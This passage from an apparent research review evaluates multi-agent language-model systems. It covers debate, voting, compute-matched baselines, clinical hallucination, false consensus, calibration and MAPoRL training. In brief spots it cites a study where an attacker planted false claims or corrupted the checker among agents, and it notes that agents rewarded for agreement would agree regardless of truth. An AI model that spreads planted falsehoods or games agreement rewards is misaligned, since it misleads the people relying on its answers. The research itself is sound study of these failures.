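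The game also assumes that when the partners cooperate successfully, their answer is almost certainly right. If they were rewarded for agreeing with each other rather than for passing a verifier's check, the same incentives would encourage them to agree whether or not they were right.

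## Accuracy of untrained groups given the same computation as one model

Many studies report that several copies of a model working together beat one copy that answers once. But the copies both exchange messages and make several attempts at the question, and a single model also improves when it takes a vote over several of its own answers or reasons for longer. To find out what the messages add, researchers have to give the single model as much computation as the group used.

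### What a discussion costs

By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, a debate among K agents over T rounds uses as many tokens as k independent answers:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Suppose a question takes 200 tokens to read and an answer takes 800 to write, so that r, the written share of a call, is 0.8. Three agents debating for two rounds make six calls of 1,000 tokens each and also read six messages of 800 tokens each. This comes to 10,800 tokens, as many as 10.8 independent answers would use. If a researcher compares this debate with a vote over three answers because there are three agents, the single model gets only slightly more than a quarter of the group's computation.

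Larger debates use far more tokens. With the same r, a debate among five agents over three rounds uses as many tokens as 47 independent answers, or 75 if every agent rereads the whole discussion each round.

The formula counts tokens read and tokens written equally, although a model reads faster than it writes because it processes its prompt in parallel and writes one token at a time. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports that in three-round debates among three small models, the agents wrote about as much text as nine independent answers would contain. The debates used 3.4 times as many tokens in total as the nine answers, but took only 1.6 times as long. They beat a single answer by 3.3 percentage points on school mathematics and 6.6 points on MMLU, but had no advantage over a majority vote of nine answers.

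### The PACE audit

For the PACE audit of November 2026, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined the results of nine published studies, covering 516 group configurations, and sorted the comparisons by what the single model had been given.

| Category | What the single model received | Comparisons | Average lead of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One answer, with the likeliest token chosen at every step | 358 | −3.2 points |
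| B | Several independent answers, usually with a vote, but no check that the total cost was equal | 360 | −5.1 points |
| C | The same limit on a named resource, such as reasoning tokens | 114 | −1.2 points |
| D | A range of budgets, compared with the group at similar cost | 2 | +2.0 points |

On average, the groups were less accurate than even a single answer. But one study made 180 of the 358 comparisons in category A and accounts for most of the gap. In the other four studies that made such comparisons, groups and single answers were about equally accurate.

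The same five studies also tested the single model with several answers, so they show how much the choice of baseline matters. In 318 pairs of comparisons, they compared the same group with one answer from the single model and with several. The group beat the single answer in 123 pairs, but in 53 of those it did not beat the several answers. Most of the 53 leads over the single answer were small enough to be due to chance.

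A baseline that uses fewer resources than the group can rule out a gain from cooperation if it does as well, but it can't confirm a gain if it does worse. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi credits a gain only when the baseline used at least as much of the resource being compared as the group did. By this rule, 51 configurations were ahead of the baseline, 356 were not, and 109 remained undecided.

The averages describe only these nine studies, not the whole field. Six of the nine are sceptical audits of multi-agent methods, the first five were not found through a systematic search, and category C contains only two studies. Some results also depend on what counts as a group. One study's average changes from −0.7 to +0.2 points if we exclude a design in which one line of reasoning passes through successive steps. Still, the average was negative in all eight studies in categories B and C.

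### Debate compared with a vote

Choi and colleagues compared debate among five agents with a vote on the answers those agents had given before debating, so the debate always used more computation than the vote. Across seven benchmarks and two small open models, average accuracy was 67.0% for a single run, 71.5% for a two-round debate and 74.7% for the vote. Debates of three or five rounds were less accurate on average than those of two.

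Much of voting's average lead over debate comes from the arithmetic test. On that test, one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 99.0% with a vote, 81.4% in a single run and 76.0% with a debate. Without arithmetic, the average lead shrinks from 3.1 points to about 1.2. On the five benchmarks other than arithmetic and school mathematics, debate among copies of Qwen matched or slightly beat voting.

In the experiment that accompanies the PACE audit, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared debate with voting and measured the tokens each used. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, debated each of 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for three rounds. They scored 56.7% with about 19,600 tokens per question, whereas a vote over sixteen independent answers scored 58.1% with about 14,000. The uncertainty range for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favour of the vote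 to 3.5 points in favour of debate, so a large benefit from debate is unlikely but a small one is possible.

The experiment also tested a mixture of agents, in which copies of the model answer separately and another copy reads their answers and writes a final one. It scored 7.2 points lower than a vote using the same amount of computation. In a placebo version of the debate, each message came from a discussion of a different question. Accuracy was 55.0%, only 1.7 points lower than with relevant messages.

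All the agents in these tests saw the same question and had no private evidence. According to the information limit, discussion should help least in this situation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore added a task that agents can only solve by pooling what they know. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate. Six other criteria together favoured the right one, and each agent saw two of them.

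A single copy with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time, while the debating agents were right 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. A vote over thirty answers based on the same partial evidence was right only 1.0% of the time with nearly the same computation, so discussion improved on voting. But the placebo messages produced a higher score than discussion, 24.8%.

The agents seem to have kept one another from abandoning the wrong candidate. They all disclosed their private evidence in full on only 6% of the items. When an agent and its four peers had all chosen the wrong candidate, the agent changed its mind 4.4% of the time after reading their messages and 63.0% of the time after reading irrelevant ones. Dividing the evidence made useful communication possible. This small model didn't manage it, but a stronger one might.

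### Debate compared with longer reasoning

A single model can also spend extra computation on one longer line of reasoning. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gave groups and single models the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning. Prompts and final answers did not count toward the limit. The paper tested four models on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The table gives average accuracy for the single model, for debate between two agents, and for a sequential group, in which a planner divides the question into steps and workers handle them in turn.

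| Limit on thinking tokens | Single model | Debate | Sequential group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 36.4% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 37.6% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 37.9% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 38.9% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 38.6% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 38.7% |

With 100 thinking tokens, both kinds of group were much more accurate than the single model. From 500 tokens upwards, the single model was more accurate on average, although debate nearly matched it at 5,000.

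Debate's large lead at 100 tokens comes mainly from Google's Gemini models. It was ahead by about 14 points on the two Gemini models and by about 2 on the two open models. Tran and Kiela could request a thinking budget from Gemini but not enforce it exactly, and groups produced more visible reasoning than a single model under the same requested budget. Part of the lead may therefore come from extra thinking.

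With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, debate also beat the single model on the harder set of questions, scoring 3 to 5 points higher at every token limit from 500 up. Prompting the single model to analyse possible interpretations before answering closed a little over half of that gap on average.

Groups do not always benefit when individual reasoning is short, because the outcome depends on whether reading counts towards the limit. In Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, an agent's reading and reasoning share one window of W tokens. The number left for reasoning is

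g = W − q − c − (n − 1)m

where q is the length of the question, c a small fixed overhead, n the number of agents and m the average length of a message. With a window of 1,000 tokens, a question of 150, an overhead of 50 and messages of 150, an agent working alone has 800 tokens for reasoning. In a group of five, it has 200. If that is too little to finish a solution, the whole group fails, and a vote among its members doesn't help.

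Nguyen and colleagues compared debate with self-consistency in 980 settings, using five open models and four reasoning tasks. Both methods had the same window and group size in each setting. Self-consistency did at least as well in 93% of settings, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. Self-consistency's advantage was largest in small windows and nearly disappeared in large ones. Tran and Kiela's groups could read one another's messages without using up their thinking budget, which probably explains why short limits favoured groups in their study but single models in Nguyen and colleagues' study.

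Groups can also outperform a single model when the input is damaged. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the input tokens with random ones, the single model did better than the sequential group, but at 70% the group was clearly better. Masking tokens had a similar effect. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single model still did better. They ran these tests on one model with a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens.

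### Gains at comparable cost

The main evidence for untrained groups comes from *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, May 2026), which tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions with many combinations of agents and rounds. A single answer was right 64.3% of the time. With up to about twenty times the computation of a single answer, the best results were 68.7% for self-consistency with ten answers, 70.0% for a two-round debate among four agents and 71.4% for a mixture of agents with five copies and four layers. Self-consistency had levelled off at around ten answers while the mixture was still improving, so drawing more samples would probably not have raised self-consistency to the mixture's accuracy.

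Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about three points, so debate's lead of 1.3 points could easily be due to chance, and the mixture's lead of 2.7 points might be too. The researchers also chose each method's best configuration on the same questions they used for the comparison, which favours debate and the mixture because they have two settings to vary while self-consistency has one. However, they found broadly similar patterns on a second benchmark and with a smaller model.

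Wunderlich and colleagues measured computation by running time, which they estimated from the number of operations and the time needed to move the model's weights through memory. Under their formulas and hardware assumptions, writing a token takes about twelve times as long as reading one, so reading the messages in a debate adds little to its running time. A count of all tokens would make the same debate appear to use much more computation. Running time is arguably closer to what an operator of the hardware pays for, so the result deserves weight even where the vote does better when compared by token count.

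An operator may do better still by using a larger model. The 70-billion-parameter model reached 64.3% accuracy with a single answer. None of the methods raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama above 53%, even with more computation than the larger model used for that answer.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, offer a way to see when discussion should beat a vote. They divide the questions into three groups. On a share v, the majority is right before the discussion. On a share h, the majority is wrong but at least one agent is right. On the remaining share n, every agent is wrong. The gain from debate over the vote is then

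hR + nI − vL

R is the chance that debate recovers a right answer held by a minority, I the chance that it finds a right answer nobody had given, and L the chance that it loses a right answer held by the majority. Suppose the majority is right at the start on 70% of questions (v), only a minority is right on 12% (h), and nobody is right on 18% (n). If R is 50%, I is 5% and L is 4%, debate raises accuracy by about 4 percentage points. If L rises to 10%, the gain disappears. As with the conformity threshold, even rare losses matter when most answers are right at the start.

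In tests with Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, debate among four agents averaged 74.8% accuracy over eight sets of questions, and a vote over twenty answers averaged 71.6%. Most of this lead comes from one set of 60 questions on moral judgement, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Over the other seven sets, debate led by an average of 0.8 points. The two methods seem to be matched by the number of answers written, which doesn't count the computation used to read them. Discussion did not improve the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, an older and smaller model. Some models may therefore be able to recognise a good minority argument, while others only mix the answers they see.

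### Tasks with separable parts

Exam questions give agents little work to divide. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested groups on six benchmarks in which agents use tools and act over many steps. They compared a single agent with four ways of organising a group in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The largest gain was on financial analysis, where the success rate rose from 34.9% for a single agent to 63.1% for a group with a coordinator, a relative improvement of 80.8%. One agent could study the news while another read company filings and a third examined the effects on operations. The coordinator then combined their findings.

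In a Minecraft planning task, where each step depends on the one before, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time and groups succeeded 17.0% to 34.6% of the time. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object. Groups assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory. Across all six benchmarks, using a group changed performance by an average of −0.3% in relative terms, but this average includes gains and losses of more than a third.

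Kim and colleagues also estimated how errors spread under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | How the agents interact | Success rate | Turns per task | Error amplification in transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No other agents | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | No messages; the system joins their outputs without comparing them | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Agents discuss with one another | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
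| Centralised | A coordinator assigns and checks the work | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus some direct messages | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

Amplification, in the last column, is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures create, based on the tokens in the transcripts. A value of 17.2 therefore does not mean that the group makes 17 times as many mistakes. When Kim and colleagues compared the share of failed tasks, they found ratios of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Amplification also had no significant effect on success once their statistical model controlled for the other features of coordination. The independent group's poor result is not evidence against self-consistency, because that group had no majority vote.

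The breakdown by type of error is more useful for judging reliability. Single agents failed to use facts they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, and a coordinator reduced this to 8.3%. More complicated arrangements introduced new failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, which affected 12.4% of cases in the hybrid groups, compared with 1.8% in the centralised ones.

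These comparisons match computation only loosely. Single agents and groups had the same overall limit on steps, and the paper reports equal budgets for reasoning tokens. But it also reports that single agents had about three times as many successes per token as centralised groups, even though their success rates were almost the same. This implies that the centralised groups used about three times as many tokens in total. Some of the gain in financial analysis could therefore come from extra computation, although the heavy losses in planning show that extra computation alone doesn't make a group succeed.

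A single agent's success rate best predicted whether a group would help. When that rate was above about 45%, adding agents usually did not improve results. This rule was right in 94% of sixteen combinations of model and benchmark from software repair and command-line work, though each test had only 20 tasks. On office tasks, however, decentralised groups did slightly better than a single agent that already succeeded 62.9% of the time. Kim, Gu and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle, in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the 2026 journal version of the study.

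### Cooperation without learning

When a developer connected ordinary models through prompts, they often gained little from working on the same question, but sometimes gained a lot on work that could be split into parts. No model in these experiments had trained with its partners, so the results can't show how much models would gain from learning to cooperate.

The equivalent test for a jointly trained group compares it with a vote among copies of an individually trained model, using the same total computation. Some tasks, such as writing a report, have no single final answer to vote on, so the individually trained model needs another way to combine its attempts, such as one last call that takes them all as input.

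Almost all these studies measure only accuracy, which can hide a loss of reliability. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment is an exception. On the MMLU-Pro questions, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer 16.4% of the time after debate, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Someone who treated unanimous agreement as a sign of truth would therefore have accepted a wrong answer about seven times as often after debate. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.271 after debate and 0.079 without it. Yet replacing the debate with a vote over its first-round answers would have changed accuracy by less than one point.

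## False claims and confidence in untrained groups

A group of models can give more correct answers while also making more false statements in its explanations. This matters when people act on the explanation as well as the answer, as doctors often do. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (October 2026), Jang, Joshi and Yu measured correct answers and false statements in the same outputs, which makes their study an unusually direct test of whether untrained groups are more reliable or only more accurate.

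### Hallucination in clinical reasoning

The study used four models: GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.2-3B, a small model with about 3 billion parameters. Each worked alone and in three kinds of group made up of its own copies.

- In the panel, three copies with specialist roles answered separately, and a moderator kept only conclusions that at least two of them supported.
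- In the debate, three copies exchanged answers over two rounds, and another copy, the aggregator, wrote the final answer.
- In the hierarchical group, three copies wrote drafts, three more wrote improved answers after reading all the drafts, and an aggregator combined these.

The systems were given three tasks of 200 items each. In the first they answered medical exam questions, and in the second they answered questions about a patient's discharge notes. In the third they had to find unsupported statements in a discharge summary and explain what was wrong with them. Every system gave a rationale, meaning the reasons for its answer.

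A separate model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, acted as judge and split each rationale into single-fact claims. On the exam questions, it checked each claim against the case, the answer options and an explanation written by a person. If these didn't settle the claim, it searched 346,691 passages of medical reference text. A claim counted as a contradiction if a reference refuted it, and as a fabrication if no reference could confirm or refute it. On the other two tasks, the judge looked for claims that contradicted the patient's documents and for pairs of claims that could not both be true. The hallucination rate is the share of claims in a rationale that have one of these faults, averaged over rationales.

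Four models, three groups and three tasks give 36 comparisons between a group and a single model. The group scored higher on the task in 23 of them, compared with about 18 expected if groups made no difference, so even the advantage in accuracy is modest. In 12 comparisons, the 95% interval for the change in hallucination excluded zero. Four of these changes were decreases, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and eight were increases, spread over the other three models. Chance alone would produce about two such results in 36, so most of the 12 are probably real.

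| Model | Hallucination rate alone, exam questions | Average change in a group, all tasks | Average change after seeing its own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | −1.1 points | −2.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 20% | +0.2 points | −1.8 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 23% | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30% | +1.7 points | +0.3 points |

The choice of model mattered far more than how the group was arranged. On the exam questions, no arrangement moved GPT-5.4-mini or Llama more than about five points from its own starting rate, while the two models were 14 points apart. Better models also hallucinated less, but this relationship disappeared among the four arrangements of any one model, so a rise in a group's score is weak evidence that it makes fewer false claims.

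DeepSeek's best group answered 89.5% of the exam questions correctly, compared with 87.5% for the model alone. In the DeepSeek panel, the share of claims that a reference refuted fell from 5.6% to 4.9%, but the share that no reference could confirm or refute rose from 14.7% to 17.4%.

The comparisons did not give the groups and the single model equal computation. A hierarchical group calls the model seven times, while the single model answers once. Most groups did not clearly reduce hallucination even with the extra computation, which weakens the case for using them.

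### What changes a group's false claims

Jang and colleagues then varied the groups to find out what drives the effect. Enlarging them from three agents to seven made almost no difference. Across two tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and Llama, only one of twelve comparisons showed a clear change.

When Llama wrote both the drafts and the final answer, references refuted 14.8% of its claims on the exam questions. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the final answer from the same drafts, the rate was 4.4%, close to the 4.2% it achieved alone. When Llama combined drafts by GPT-5.4-mini, the rate was 3.1%. One strong model in either role was enough to lower the rate, but the mixed groups did not clearly improve on GPT-5.4-mini alone.

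Weak drafts can still make a better model's output less accurate. On the discharge summaries, 9.6% of claims contradicted the source when Qwen combined its own drafts, compared with 32.0% when it combined Llama's.

In every group, a model at some point reads earlier text and decides what to keep, so the researchers tested how well each model corrects itself. They gave each model a list of the flagged claims from its own rationale and asked it to answer again. On the exam questions, they also included the passages that refuted those claims. GPT-5.4-mini cut its refuted claims by 53%, DeepSeek by 31% and Qwen by 19%. Llama's 10% reduction could be due to chance, and its fabrications rose slightly.

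The four models rank in the same order in the last two columns of the table, so those that use corrections better are also the ones that groups help more, or harm less. With four models, a perfect match would arise by chance once in 24 times, so this is only a promising explanation. The test also made correction easier than it is in a group, where agents must first find the errors. Some of the improvement may be luck, because the researchers reran only rationales with flagged claims and counted the rest as unchanged. A fresh attempt would therefore tend to look better even if the model ignored the feedback. Llama failed to improve despite this bias, which strengthens the evidence that it uses corrections poorly.

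All these figures depend on the judge. Two of the researchers labelled 350 items without seeing its verdicts and agreed with each other on 64% of single claims and 72% of pairs. After correction for chance, their agreement was between 0.41 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, and the judge's agreement with them was between 0.44 and 0.55. The judge therefore did about as well as a person, on a task where people often disagree. Random mistakes by the judge would mostly make differences between systems harder to detect, but if style affects its verdicts, the results could show a difference between groups and single models where there is none.

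The fabrication rate is an upper bound, since a claim that the references do not cover may still be true. The measure also does not count important findings that a rationale leaves out. The models ran with their reasoning modes switched off and without tools, and an agent that can look things up might behave differently.

### How a false claim survives discussion

Whereas Jang and colleagues measured the text that groups produced, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined what happened inside groups. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, they listed ten kinds of failure from the logs of six medical group systems, then used a language model to look for these failures in 14,400 cases.

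| Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| An agent repeats its initial view instead of going back to the evidence | 98.4% |
| An agent with a specialist role gives no specialist reasoning | 42.7% |
| The final step favours an answer because of the role of the agent that gave it | 28.8% |
| An agent states something about the patient or image that the source does not support | 16.6% |
| The final step ignores contradictions between the agents' reasons | 5.5% |
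| A wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 5.1% |

Agents usually introduced unsupported observations when they first read a case, before any discussion, and these observations often persisted. In one example, an agent chose the right answer to a question about a pathology image but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp. Later agents relied on this mistake, and the group unanimously chose a wrong answer. More discussion could not help because the agents were discussing the description instead of the image.

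Role labels made the problem worse. In a case involving a pelvic scan, two specialist agents kept to one answer, but the final answer was that of the agent labelled "Radiology". A label in a prompt does not give a model training in radiology. Such deference occurred in 35% of first summaries and 69% of third ones, although cases that need a third summary may be harder.

The top figure in the table is less alarming than it looks, because a case counts even if the failure happens only once, and because repeating a correct view does no harm. The automated auditor was also too strict: when medical experts reviewed 400 of its verdicts, they rejected 48 of the 200 failures it had flagged and found 6 failures among the 200 cases it had passed. The audit shows that agents often fail to remove one another's unsupported claims. It did not count such claims by single models in the same way, so it cannot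 show that groups make more of them.

The way agents are connected might affect how far a false claim spreads. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) borrowed the reproduction number from epidemiology, where a value above 1 means an infection keeps spreading. Six agents answered general knowledge questions over five rounds, mostly while an attacker planted false claims or corrupted the checker. False claims spread least when the agents were connected in a ring and most when a few well-connected agents were hubs.

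Jamshidi also tested three defences. Checking claims against outside sources reduced the hallucination rate from 11.8% to 8.9%, more than giving unreliable agents less weight (9.7%) or cutting them off (10.4%). All three together reduced it to 7.2%. These results deserve caution because some of the paper's figures conflict. For example, it gives the reproduction number without an attack as both 0.34 and 0.04.

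*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), by contrast, found that network connectivity did not explain the outcome in simulations with up to 10,000 agents. Populations built from four of the eight tested models confidently adopted false claims. This fits the clinical results, where the model mattered more than the arrangement. However, the two network studies used different conditions, and an attacker who controls a hub may have influence that ordinary agents lack.

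### Where conferring reduced false claims

The largest reduction comes from groups that pass a text along a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B on questions from ten fields. Each agent read the question and all previous answers before writing its own. In chains of three, the average hallucination score fell by about 36%, from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

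Over the same chains, factual accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.9%. The scoring method suggests how the score could improve while accuracy fell. Part of the score compares each claim with a list of reference facts and gives the worst mark to any claim that resembles none of them. An agent can therefore improve the score by deleting details that are missing from the list, even if they are true. The improvement may reflect both real corrections and a shift to safer statements. Comparing the first and last agents also doesn't show whether one model revising its own text twice would have done as well.

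The four decreases for GPT-5.4-mini are smaller but easier to interpret, because the same judge compared a group with a single model on the same items. On the exam questions, the hallucination rate was 15.3% for the single model and 13.1% for the panel. Du and colleagues also reported in 2023 that debate improved biographical accuracy. Given both results, conferring probably removes false claims sometimes, but the effect has to be measured for each model.

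### Confidence in the maze experiment

False claims do less harm when the model making them also reports its uncertainty. The chained-parity theorems imply that agents with different evidence should gain by exchanging probabilities instead of choices, if the probabilities are trustworthy. Shi and colleagues tested this with language models in a maze.

The maze is a grid of six by six cells with a single solution, and about 30% of the cells are walls. Two agents each see a different half of the cells, so that together they see everything. They take turns to send four messages before every move, and one wrong move ends the attempt. The researchers tested four OpenAI models, ten times each on 30 mazes, with different kinds of message:

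- the move the agent prefers;
- the probability, in the agent's own estimate, that each of the four directions is correct;
- sampled probabilities, which show how often the model chose each direction in ten separate attempts.

Stated probabilities contain more information than a single move, but they helped GPT-4.1-mini only slightly. They worked no better than moves, or worked worse, with GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. The probabilities did not match how often the moves were right, so the receiving agent could not distinguish good evidence from a confident guess.

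Shi and colleagues then corrected each agent's probabilities before passing them on. A small neural network, trained on 100 other mazes with known solutions, took the agent's raw probabilities and the previous corrected message and produced new probabilities. With the previous message as an input, the network can adjust for agents that lean towards what their partner has just said, as Bob did in the chained-parity example.

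After four rounds of messages, this recalibration at least doubled the average share of mazes solved for every model. A small improvement in the accuracy of each move can produce a gain this large. The shortest possible path has ten moves, so if each move independently has an 80% chance of being right, a pair of agents would solve about 11% of ten-move mazes. At 86%, it would solve about 22%.

Some of the gain had little to do with confidence. The path runs from the top left to the bottom right, and the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. The researchers tried a crude rule that replaced any forecast favouring up or left with equal chances of down and right. For GPT-5.4-nano, this rule did about as well as recalibration. For GPT-5, recalibration was slightly better after several rounds, which suggests that recalibration also recovered some information about the agent's uncertainty.

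Sampled probabilities worked as well as recalibration for GPT-4.1-mini but took ten times as many calls, and they did not help GPT-5.4-nano. Sending the partner's full response worked worst. Success was close to zero, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it had the whole map. The prompt told agents to hurry because their moves were timed, so they might have done better without that instruction.

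Recalibration cannot add information that a message lacks. Shi and colleagues also trained small networks specifically for the maze, then deliberately distorted their probabilities. Performance collapsed, but a correction that took the previous message into account restored nearly all of it, because the distorted forecasts still contained good information. The language models performed far worse than these networks even after recalibration, probably because the models' forecasts contained less information to begin with.

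Recalibration also works in ordinary debate. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) let agents state their confidence and adjusted it with Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy on questions with known answers. This consistently reduced calibration error in the final round. In both studies, the improvement came from outside data about when the model is right. Developers can recalibrate a single model in the same way, so neither result shows that conversation itself improves calibration.

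### Why agreement after discussion is weak evidence

Many systems use agreement among agents in place of stated confidence. How well this works depends on whether the agents reached their answers separately. The three independent models from the voting example, each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, all agree on 52% of them, and those answers are right 98.5% of the time. On the other 48% they split two to one and the majority is right only 80% of the time, so a user can trust the unanimous answers and check the rest.

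Suppose the models read one another's answers, and any model in the minority always switches to the majority answer. The group is still right on 89.6% of questions, but it is now unanimous on every question. The user has lost the only sign of which answers were doubtful, which for a single agent would be called a loss of discrimination.

Real debates come close to this. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups of three agents debated for up to twelve rounds. By the end, 94% to 99% of the groups that had started with a disagreement were unanimous, compared with about 36% when agents reconsidered their answers alone. Groups that had split two to one and later became unanimous settled on the original majority's answer on 73% to 83% of questions, so the third agent's vote usually added no new judgement.

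Convergence need not lead to the truth. As *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) recounts, the statistician Morris DeGroot showed in 1974 that agents who repeatedly average their opinions with one another's reach a consensus that depends only on their starting opinions and the weight given to each. If three agents initially give a statement probabilities of 20%, 30% and 70%, and give all three opinions equal weight, they will settle on 40% whether or not the statement is true.

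The tone of a prompt can make agents more likely to agree. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared agents whose prompts described their relations with one another as positive or negative. On questions with a right answer, positive relations led to more consensus in all six comparisons with open models, but in only one of six with GPT models. In some settings, agents agreed more often but were right less often when they did.

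Checking the agents' reasons does not fully solve the problem. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, compared the reasoning of medical agents that had chosen the same answer. After a round of debate, a program found fewer contradictions between the agents, but their reasoning had also become slightly less similar. The drop in contradictions is uncertain. About 15% of questions ended without any two agents agreeing, and counting those questions as complete contradictions turns the drop into a rise.

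A stricter prompt, which required agents to name the medical fact behind each claim and say whether they accepted the others' claims, made their reasoning more alike. But similar reasoning is not necessarily better evidence, because it can also result from agents copying one another's arguments. Two agents that reach an answer by different but compatible routes give a stronger reason to believe it.

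Keeping agents apart stops them from copying each other, but their agreement is still not trustworthy because models can make the same mistakes without communicating. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 separate answers from the GPT-4.1 family, released in 2025. On a set of difficult science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's fifty answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was about as accurate overall, but its answers agreed less often, and when at least 80% of them did agree, the majority answer was wrong 36% of the time. Asking it to reason step by step lowered this error rate to 28%. Agreement predicted correctness for every model tested, but only weakly.

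Discussion removes much of the remaining disagreement that could flag a doubtful answer. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that a single round of debate eliminated almost all disagreement, and that by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. Substituting a verifier's vote for an agent's corrected some wrong decisions before the debate but none afterwards, when no vote was close enough for one ballot to change the result. A system that sends doubtful questions to a verifier or a person should therefore record the agents' first answers and use those to decide which questions to send.

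## Joint training rewarded for correct answers

Ordinary models often give up right answers during a discussion and agree on a wrong one. One remedy is to hold the discussions during training and reward the models when their answers are correct. This has raised accuracy in several experiments, sometimes by a large amount. It is harder to tell whether the models learned to cooperate or would have done just as well training alone.

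### How MAPoRL trains a discussion

MAPoRL, the method of Park and colleagues, trains agents through the cooperative debate of Du and colleagues. The agents answer alone and then discuss for two further rounds. After each round, a verifier gives every answer a score between 0 and 1, and the agents see these scores before they answer again. Reinforcement learning then updates each agent's weights.

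The verifier is a small language model trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. It correctly judged about 91% of answers in school mathematics and 92% on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another.

The reward for an answer depends partly on what happens afterwards. If later rounds count as much as the current one, an agent's reward in round t of T is

R = (v + m₍t+1₎ + … + m₍T₎) / (T − t + 1)

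Here v is the score of the agent's own answer, and each m is the average score of all the agents' answers in a later round. Suppose an agent's answer in the second of three rounds scores 0.4 but points out a mistake, and the final answers average 0.9. The agent's reward is (0.4 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.65. An agent whose answer scores 0.8 but confuses its partners, so that the final answers average 0.5, gets the same reward.

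The paper's list of experimental settings includes a simpler reward that counts only the agent's own later answers. It is therefore unclear how much the effect on partners contributed to the results. In the main experiment, training began with the second round, so the first answers came from the unmodified model.

### Results of the discussion training

Park and colleagues trained two copies of Phi-3-mini, a small open model from 2024, and tested the result in groups of three. The table shows how individual answers to school mathematics problems changed from one round to the next, as shares of all answers.

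| | Untrained, round 2 | Untrained, round 3 | Trained, round 2 | Trained, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected | 10.2% | 4.9% | 14.3% | 3.6% |
| Right answers abandoned | 9.1% | 9.9% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Right after the round | 68.8% | 63.9% | 79.7% | 80.9% |

Both groups of agents started at 67.7%. The untrained agents gained one point in the second round and lost five points in the third, even though they could write answers twice as long. The trained agents gained twelve points and maintained that gain.

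These figures give the two rates that determine the conformity threshold. In the second round, training raised the chance that a wrong agent became right from 32% to 44% and cut the chance that a right agent became wrong from 13% to 3%. This raises the threshold from about 70% to 93%, so discussion could help a much stronger group of agents after training than before.

On ANLI, the trained agents abandoned more right answers in the second round than the untrained ones (8.6% against 7.2%), but they also corrected more wrong ones (12.7% against 7.6%). Training had made them more likely to change their answers, and on this test the net effect was higher final accuracy (53.2% against 46.9%).

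The trained models were no better at solving problems alone. Given only the question, the original model solved 60.9% of the school mathematics problems, and the models trained for rounds two and three solved 60.4% and 61.1%. The improvement therefore came from how they used the discussion.

This result does not necessarily show cooperation in a strong sense, because the agents could see the verifier's scores. A model that learned only to copy the highest-scored answer would also correct more mistakes and abandon fewer right answers. The experiment omitted a natural comparison, in which one model writes several answers and keeps the one with the best score. It also did not test a single agent trained to revise its own drafts, although the paper notes that MAPoRL with one agent is exactly that.

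The skill carried over to a task the models had not trained on. Agents trained on ANLI reached 0.720 in the third round of school mathematics, compared with 0.640 for untrained agents. Agents trained on school mathematics reached 0.507 on ANLI, compared with 0.468 for untrained agents. This transfer could reflect a general ability to weigh arguments or just a habit of trusting high scores, since the scores look the same in both tasks.

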